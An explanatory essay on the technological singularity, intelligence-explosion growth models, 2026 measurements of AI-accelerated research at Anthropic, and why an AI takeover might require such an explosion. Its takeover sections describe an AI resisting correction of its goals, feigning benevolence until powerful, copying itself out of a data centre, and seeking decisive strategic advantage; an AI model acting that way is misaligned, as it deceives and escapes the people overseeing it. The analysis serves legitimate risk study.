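# The technological singularity as a precondition for AI rebellion, and the transhumanist debate over whether to want it

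## What do "singularity", "intelligence explosion" and "AI rebellion" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the further course of history fast and hard to predict. Many accounts of it depend on an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve machines and each improvement helps with the next. An AI rebellion is a separate idea, in which AI systems act against the will of the people responsible for directing them. Many writers hold that a rebellion could overpower humanity only after an intelligence explosion, but that an explosion alone would not make this happen. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, have disagreed since the 1990s about whether to hope for a singularity.

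### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion the form that later writers quote. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put it, the argument has five steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
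3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The first three steps are close to true by definition, but the argument could fail at the fourth. A machine that out-designs every human engineer can build something better than a human could, but it may not be able to build something better than itself, or to keep making gains at a useful pace. "Unquestionably" is therefore stronger than the premises justify, and later writers have built growth models to find out when the gains would compound.

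Good also had to explain why anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost, though he gave no calculation to support this. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against the five steps, which concern only what would happen if such a machine existed.

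Good's proviso about docility takes up half a sentence and is easy to miss, but he had thought about control before. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted an "explosion" that might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Alan Turing had raised the matter even earlier. Wilks (2019), *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his 1951 warning that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, say by turning off the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel greatly humbled.

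Good still favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist J. M. Keynes, but added that the sign was uncertain, meaning the machine could instead do harm on that scale. From the beginning, then, whether an intelligence explosion would happen was a separate question from whether it would benefit humanity.

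### Vinge's singularity and the three schools

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the modern use to a 1983 article in *Omni* magazine by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defines the singularity as the point at which people must discard their old models of the world because technology has created entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought that von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, and that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

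Vinge listed four ways in which such minds might come about:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence
- large computer networks that do so together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the person using the computer counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Only the first is an AI project in the usual sense, and Vinge suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier route. A singularity in his sense could therefore arrive without any AI capable of rebelling. He expected an explosion to follow in any case, because greater minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater minds on a shorter timescale. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended as of October 2026. He also thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that an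 ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, tried to separate them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), which gave each school of thought a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

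The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who expect change to continue at its past rate will underestimate it. The school's strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. For example, someone might extend Moore's law (the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099 and read off the year in which computers overtake the brain, without assuming that any machine improves itself.

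Vinge's event horizon school makes the core claim that minds smarter than ours would make the future different in kind, and the strong claim that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky's example is IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess as well as it did. Finney (1998), in a discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list, spelled out a similar analogy, in which we would understand posthumans as little as insects understand human society. But the chess example doesn't fully support the strong claim, because an opponent who has no idea of Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. Likewise, someone could predict that machines would succeed in an AI takeover without knowing how they would do it.

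Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in the third school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence can increase through a feedback loop. For example, people with brain-computer interfaces might use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces, and the people who receive those would do the same. The strong claim is that this loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence rises far beyond the human level before it meets any physical limit. If the average were below one, the process would die out. At an average of one half, a first improvement would lead to only one more in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on).

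The core claims support one another, but the strong claims do not. Using Moore's law to describe 2099, after smarter-than-human AI has arrived, means making a prediction that the event horizon rules out. It also assumes that the old pace continues, whereas the explosion school expects it to quicken once the thinking runs on transistors instead of neurons. Even so, people have kept conflating the terms, sometimes in Yudkowsky's own organisation. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that later authors had called Good's explosion "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil and Vinge, the leading figures of the two other schools. According to *The Singularity Wars*, the organisation eventually sold its annual Singularity Summit and the whole "Singularity" brand to Singularity University and became the Machine Intelligence Research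 Institute.

### Superintelligence and takeoff

An intelligence explosion is a process that might produce a superintelligent mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term to a wide public, uses it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Generality is essential to the idea. Wilks points out that plenty of specialist machines already do arithmetic, play champion chess and Go, or land aircraft in fog.

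Vinge also distinguished "weakly" from "strongly" superhuman minds. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would be weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. Speed alone might never produce the second type. For example, a dog's mind sped up to live through a thousand years of a dog's experience would probably not arrive at a single human insight.

Superintelligence and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Human engineers might build a superintelligence through decades of ordinary research, with little help from a feedback loop. Or a feedback loop might start, produce some impressive gains and stall well below superintelligence.

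Writers call the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts days or weeks, and a slow one lasts years. Vinge was imagining a fast takeoff when he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first awakening. But AI systems could also take several years to improve their successors, and human researchers could in principle find a method that produced a sudden jump without any help from AI. The speed of takeoff mainly affects how long people have to notice that something is going wrong and respond.

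### Rebellion, takeover and malice

An AI takeover is an AI rebellion that succeeds, after which humans can no longer decide their own future. HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*, rebels and kills most of the crew before the surviving astronaut disconnects it. A takeover differs from a failed rebellion like this mostly in how much power the AI has. A quite limited system can defy its operators, but they can switch it off. A takeover requires a system, or many systems together, that people cannot stop. Much of the later debate concerns whether this takes a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. By these definitions, a dictator who seizes power with obedient machines has not caused an AI takeover, because the machines did not rebel.

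Fiction has also shaped ideas about why machines would rebel. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article for *Fortune*, Burck (1964) listed two old stories as expressions of the same fear: Frankenstein's monster, who tortures and destroys his creator, and the sorcerer's apprentice, who almost drowns his world. The monster acts from resentment, but the enchanted broom in the apprentice's story has no grievance. It fetches water as the apprentice ordered and continues after he wants it to stop.

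Most theorists of AI takeover have in mind something like the broom, an AI that could harm people without hating them. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described a future in which superintelligences whose goals place no value on human beings take us apart for "spare atoms". The Oxford Martin School (2014), announcing Bostrom's book, compared humanity's position to that of the many animal species whose fate now depends more on humans than on the animals themselves.

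Even without a revolt against a master, this could be called a rebellion, because an AI with no grudge might still resist correction. Yudkowsky explains why with an example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. By the same reasoning, a machine with a harmful goal would have reason to stop its engineers from replacing that goal. Yudkowsky presents this as a rough argument about minds advanced enough to modify themselves precisely. If it is right, an AI that causes harm as a by-product of its goal would also defy human orders, even without resentment.

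### The claim under test

In the common view, an AI takeover requires an intelligence explosion, but an explosion would not necessarily lead to a takeover. That would also depend on other factors, such as the resulting AI's goals.

People hold either a strong or a weak version of the first half of this view. The strong version is that AI cannot take over without an intelligence explosion. A single credible route by which AI could overpower humanity without one would refute it. The weak version is that takeover is much less likely without an explosion, just as people who have never smoked can get lung cancer but do so far more rarely than smokers. One alternative route would not refute this version. A critic would have to show that the alternative routes carry a substantial share of the danger.

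Both versions concern takeover, not rebellion as such, which requires only a system that disobeys. They also concern an intelligence explosion, not superintelligence in general. If engineers built a superintelligence slowly and by hand, and it then overpowered humanity, the strong version would be false, even though the takeover would still have needed a superintelligence.

### Transhumanists and Singularitarians

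Transhumanists carried on much of the early debate about whether to want any of this. More (2001), in a lexicon for the Extropians, the transhumanist group he led, defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces its background to the Enlightenment and to Francis Bacon's project of mastering nature to improve human life.

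Singularitarians are a narrower group. Mark Plus, an Extropian writer, coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky says that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, received it, and added activism to its meaning. From *The Singularitarian Principles* onwards, he used it for someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. Expecting a singularity was no longer enough, so Vinge, who expected one with some dread, might not have qualified. Yudkowsky also required a willingness to share the fate of the rest of humanity. This excluded anyone who hoped to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind, but not someone who believed that the singularity would exterminate all of humanity, including himself.

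## How would an intelligence explosion work, and has one begun?

Whether Good's fourth step holds depends on two opposing effects. A more capable AI does more research in a month, so the next improvement comes sooner. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more research than the last. An intelligence explosion happens only if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

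### The growth equation

Let A stand for the capability of AI systems, and suppose that these systems do the research that raises A. Economists usually write a feedback loop of this kind as

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left side is the speed at which capability, A, grows. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r describes the returns to putting capability back into research. Doubling A doubles the speed of growth if r is 1, less than doubles it if r is below 1, and more than doubles it if r is above 1.

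Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.5 a year. Capability then grows as follows:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 years | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 years | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |

With r at 0.5, capability A follows (1 + t/4)², where t is the time in years. A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. It takes about 1.7 years to reach 2 and another 2.3 years to reach 4. With r at 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 1.4 years. With r at 1.5, A follows 1/(1 − t/4)². The first three doublings take about 14, 10 and 7 months, and at year four the formula divides by zero. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity, a much narrower idea than Vinge's.

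For the first year, however, the three curves nearly coincide, and the highest ends the year only 14% above the lowest. With a year of noisy measurements, it would be hard to tell the start of an explosion from growth that is about to fade, and this is a problem for all the evidence from 2026.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. Something would stop the process before year four, just as crowding eventually stops exponential population growth. But the equation could still describe the process well until then, and those few years might cover a very large range of capabilities.

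### What makes r high or low

Ord traces several recent models to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 described technological progress with the equation

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is above 0, because ideas get harder to find as more are found. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model is always slower than exponential.

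AI could change this by making L grow along with A. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses its chips, each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Jones's equation then becomes the simple growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1. But if β is 0.8, r is only 0.8, and growth is slower than exponential even though AI does all the research.

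r is high if AI researchers can divide up the work without much duplication and good ideas remain plentiful. Scarce computing power lowers r, because most ideas in AI research need testing on expensive chips. A million AI researchers with no chips for experiments might achieve little more than a thousand would.

Ord notes that this is strictly a model of an efficiency explosion, because it adds AI researchers without making them more intelligent. He therefore considers it something of a lower bound. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better.

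Yudkowsky posed the question in similar terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report that followed his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He thought the key issue was "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Someone invests computing power or better algorithms, gets cognitive labour in return, and uses it to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. The return on this reinvestment is the additional labour the new minds supply.

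Yudkowsky looked for historical processes that might show how the returns behave, rather than estimating an exponent, and he relied most on human evolution. Our ancestors' brains more than tripled in volume over a few million years. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would have stopped favouring growth if extra cognition had quickly become less useful. He concluded that the returns to improving a brain do not fall steeply anywhere between the ape and the human level.

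He also argued that the slow progress of science is weak evidence about how fast a self-improving AI would advance. Governments have paid for many more scientists without getting proportionally more discoveries, but the added scientists have the same kind of brain as the old ones. An AI that improved its own design would be adding better brains.

The evolutionary evidence is suggestive, but evolution lacked the crucial feedback loop, because natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains grew. The human case might show that good ideas for improving minds were not running out, meaning that β was small over that range. It doesn't show how much research a better mind could do, or whether β stays small above the human level. Yudkowsky knew that the historical cases could be read in several ways, and he asked people on every side to write down their curves for the returns and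 say which ones history had already ruled out.

### Software, chips and factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. They differ in the work AI would have to take over and how long each round takes. The last column gives the room for growth in "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

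| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months to refit factories and print chips | About 65% | About a millionfold |
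| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate these roughly in the order of the table, so the loop that starts earliest would also be the quickest. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can turn observations of their own engineers into training data. Chip engineers work at other companies and pass on much of what they know from master to apprentice, and automating factories would require advanced robots.

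The estimate for software is based on how much efficiency researchers have gained from each increase in effort. Forethought's central figure is that doubling the cognitive input to AI research leads to 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1, and the range extends well to both sides of 1, so the 50% mostly reflects ignorance. In Jones's model, the 1.2 corresponds to λ divided by β, not to the exponent r. For example, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 would produce 1.2 but make r 1.1.

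Acceleration looks more likely for chip production because robots that can build every part of a factory can also build more robots. Twice as many robots would then produce twice as much, and any improvement in robot design would raise output further. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% with all three loops. These figures exclude regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chance is lower.

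An intelligence explosion could therefore still happen if the software loop failed. Forethought describes a "gradual" scenario in which progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only once robots are building chip factories. In its "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and the slower loops take over later. People would have years to notice the gradual version but perhaps only months to notice a software explosion.

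### Ord's result on generation time

AI systems improve in steps. A company trains a model, uses it to help design the next one, and waits for that one to finish training. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. The growth equation instead treats progress as continuous, as if every tiny improvement went straight back into research. Ord shows that the generation time matters much more than such continuous models suggest.

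If r is again 1.5 but improvements arrive only at the end of each one-year generation, A is about 8.8 at year four, when the continuous version becomes infinite. With three-month generations, it is about 40. Shorter generations bring the curve closer to the continuous one, but A stays finite at year four for any fixed generation length, because only a finite number of generations fit into four years and each adds a finite amount.

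Capability can become infinite by some date only if the generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit in before then. Ray Solomonoff imagined something like this in 1985. If AI researchers ran on the chips they were improving, and the first doubling of chip speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together would take four years. However, if the generations lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, and capability would not become infinite by any date, however large the gain in each generation.

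Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, since training an AI model and making a chip both take time. A vertical asymptote is therefore harder to reach than recent models imply. Growth can still be faster than exponential, and in his stepwise models it usually is when returns are high enough. The one-year version of the example passes 4,000 by year eight.

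Ord's result is only partly reassuring, because a takeover would not require infinite capability, only a lead that people could not respond to in time. A loop with three-month generations might produce such a lead. His result also implies that a takeoff lasting days would need either a loop much shorter than today's training runs or an enormous gain within a single generation.

### Objections from Thorstad and Benthall

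In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly assumed the growth they needed to prove. He argues that ideas become harder to find, that a process tends to move only as fast as its slowest part, and that chips face physical limits. He adds that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

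Thorstad's evidence on ideas comes from Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping it going in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This sharp decline in productivity per researcher does not settle whether progress would accelerate, because the growth equation already accounts for it through β. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Forethought finds a similar ratio for hardware and takes it as a reason to expect acceleration. Thorstad's point is stronger for software, where the estimates are much closer to 1.

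The chess example has a different problem, because Thorstad's linear gains can look explosive on another scale. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line over time, but as Ord explains, the rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent. Chess programs have improved exponentially on that measure. The choice of scale is also a problem for the people Thorstad is criticising, since "orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning without specified units.

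The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer in the abstract. If experiments took up half of research time, and AI made everything else a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast. People who expect an explosion reply that clever researchers would find ways to run fewer experiments, but how many fewer is an empirical question.

In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), the computer scientist Sebastian Benthall accepted Bostrom's formula for the rate of growth in intelligence, which is the effort put into improvement divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He asked how recalcitrance would change for prediction, an ability any dangerous AI would need. A rational predictor starts with some beliefs and updates them on data. An AI could rewrite itself to do this calculation better, but once it was close to the best possible calculation, it could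 improve only by getting more data. Rewriting itself would not provide that data, so recalcitrance would rise and the explosion would stop.

This argument is sound for a program that has only itself to work on. But the best predictions possible from existing data might be far better than any human's, in which case the program could far surpass humans before it reached the limit. AI systems at AI companies can also get new data, because they write code, run experiments on large stocks of chips and learn from the results. In mathematics and programming, they can produce their own practice problems and check the answers. Benthall's limit should matter more in fields like war or politics, where data come slowly and nobody can generate them inside a computer.

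### Measurements before November 2026

Until 2026, most of this debate relied on history and on guesses about parameters. Since then, AI systems have been doing enough AI research for people to try measuring the feedback loop directly. Much of this measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a February 2026 update, METR thought the tools had probably become more helpful since then, but it had only very weak evidence about the size of the change. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and its time records were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

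Surveys give larger estimates of AI's effect on productivity. In one that METR published in May 2026, respondents typically thought that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. They also estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025, around the time when it was slowing down the developers METR studied. The two groups were different, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with self-reports. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR also thought that the company's survey of its staff about their use of its Claude models provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

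Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July METR calculated that if researchers had spent half of their time coding, and coding and other work each contribute to research in a standard way, eight times as much code would make a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. The figure drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code the most. AI also writes wordier code than people do. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold, and productivity only doubles.

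In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. At that time, the company had not found a sustained doubling in the speed of its overall progress. The two findings are consistent, because if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, overall progress would be only about a third faster.

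### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Two months later METR gave a higher estimate. A small team had spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It mainly used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central result. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one.

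METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounted for perhaps 80% of it, although other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. People were still in charge, and AI mostly assisted them rather than doing research on its own. METR also found no significant bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, that might stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident in its final view. The finding is some evidence against Thorstad and Benthall, but only over a short period.

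Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it hard to say exactly how much.

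The public evidence is also sensitive to method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR's own list of weaknesses, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. On the other hand, METR thought it might have given too little weight to recent, renewed increases in some growth rates.

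### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each number measures. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both could be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her argument goes as follows:

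- Capabilities grow through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the two had been contributing equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to go twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
- Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, so by four to nine times.
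- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. After several months at the new pace, the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

The result is close to what the staff reported, but the match is weaker confirmation than it seems. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and the squaring rule depends on her assumption that labour and compute matter equally. METR's surveys also suggest that people overrate how much AI helps them.

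The evidence also comes from different models. In September the writer Ramez Naam argued in a guest post on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that an intelligence explosion was not imminent and that progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. METR had data on three Anthropic models that nobody outside the company could use, and including them made a large difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could support a single jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Even if he is right, the finding would apply to only one company, and progress across the field could be steadier.

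Naam also makes arguments that do not depend on the recent rate. He thinks that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that diminishing returns will make each further speed-up require exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Noahpinion also discusses, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude from a model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Garicano and Imas could be right about rising costs even if METR is right about Anthropic's speed, because a company that spends much more can go faster for a while despite poor returns.

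Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects the returns to stay high. Patel compares AI research to competitive programming and well-defined mathematics, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years because it could check its answers and practise thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human. By Cotra's reasoning, however, a fiftyfold increase in labour would speed up the discovery of algorithms only about sevenfold if compute for experiments stayed the same.

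### Whether the loop is feeding itself

Recursive self-improvement is clearly under way, in the sense that AI does some of the work that produces more capable AI. An intelligence explosion also requires the growth rate of capability to keep rising. Dividing the growth equation by A gives this rate as k·A^(r−1). If r is 1.5, the rate doubles every time A quadruples. If r is 1, the rate rises only if k does. Giving every engineer a capable AI assistant might raise k once, and so might discovering a productive new training method. Either would look like METR's result after a year, but the growth rate would then stop rising.

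Tom Davidson, whose earlier work supplied Forethought's estimate of 1.2, draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks METR's findings strongly support the view that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but they only moderately raise his estimate of an explosion after that. He was surprised by how much research labour a moderate gain in capability had supplied. The pace doubled despite shortages of compute, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic views on bottlenecks, though shortages could still slow progress later. He also notes that anyone who denies that AI caused the recent acceleration has to conclude that AI progress is easier than it used to look, since it sped up anyway.

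Anthropic now expects its own research to pass a threshold in its safety policy, which is set at AI roughly doubling the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already argued that the company's mid-July models might have crossed this early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

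A second doubling at Anthropic, without faster growth in compute or staff, would be much better evidence of an explosion than the doubling METR reported, but it may be hard to detect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that the abilities of public models that matter most for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

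## Why would an AI need an intelligence explosion to overpower humanity?

The usual argument is that humanity starts with an enormous advantage, which an AI could overcome only by becoming far more capable before anyone had time to respond. An intelligence explosion is the best-known way this could happen, though faster AI research does not by itself give an AI power over people.

### The argument in six steps

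Different writers supply different parts of the argument, but together they amount to this:

1. Humans control the hardware that AI systems run on. They also have the institutions, the weapons and the numbers.
2. An AI of roughly human ability could not overcome these advantages. People would notice what it was doing, outmatch it and switch it off.
3. If AI improves gradually, people get warnings from weaker systems and time to build defences. Rival AIs of similar ability also stand in the way of any one that rebels.
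4. An AI could therefore win only if it became far more capable than everyone else, rival AIs included, before they could respond.
5. Only an intelligence explosion would open up so large a gap so quickly.
6. So an AI takeover requires an intelligence explosion.

The first two premises are plausible for a single AI. If a program with the skills of a good hacker copied itself out of its company's data centre, it would still have to find computers to run on and money to pay for them, while hiding from people who had the same skills, many more colleagues and the power to cut off its electricity. But "human ability" becomes ambiguous once there are many copies. A million cooperating copies, each as good as a skilled engineer, would be more like a large organisation than a person. Whether people could outmatch them would depend on the defences people had built by then and the other AI systems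 they could use.

This is why the argument depends most on the third premise. The premise is true only if every slow route to a takeover would fail, and that depends on what people do with the time they have. Warnings would help only if weaker AIs misbehaved where people could see it. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because being destroyed would stop it from achieving its goals. An earlier AI that was worse at deception might give itself away, but people would then have to take the incident seriously. Rival AIs would protect humanity only if they took its side.

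The fifth premise is also open to doubt, since a sudden breakthrough by human researchers would create the same gap without a feedback loop.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom calls a gap large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to one chapter of his book, Katja Grace (2014) explains that the advantage need not be purely technological. How large it has to be depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the holder might have to withstand every attack others could make. An AI that could release a deadly virus but could not protect its own data centres would be extremely dangerous, but it would not have a decisive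 strategic advantage.

Someone with such an advantage could use it to create what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making agency at the world level strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A singleton could be an AI or a tyranny, but it could also be a democratic world government that can prevent wars and enforce its treaties.

The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might also decline to use it. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one reader suggested that the United States might have dominated the world while it alone had atomic bombs. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. In any case, the United States did not try. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton. For example,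 a government might refuse a gamble with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it.

Takeoff speed determines how much a head start helps. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A rival three months behind would not have started its own takeoff by the time the leader finished a one-week takeoff, but it would be close behind for most of a ten-year one. Even a rival that started before the leader finished could end up far behind, because growth accelerates and most of the gains come near the end. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates a fast takeoff in its textbook by asking readers to imagine an AI improving as much every day as OpenAI's models did in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

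### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose that two projects follow the same path, with one of them L months ahead. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

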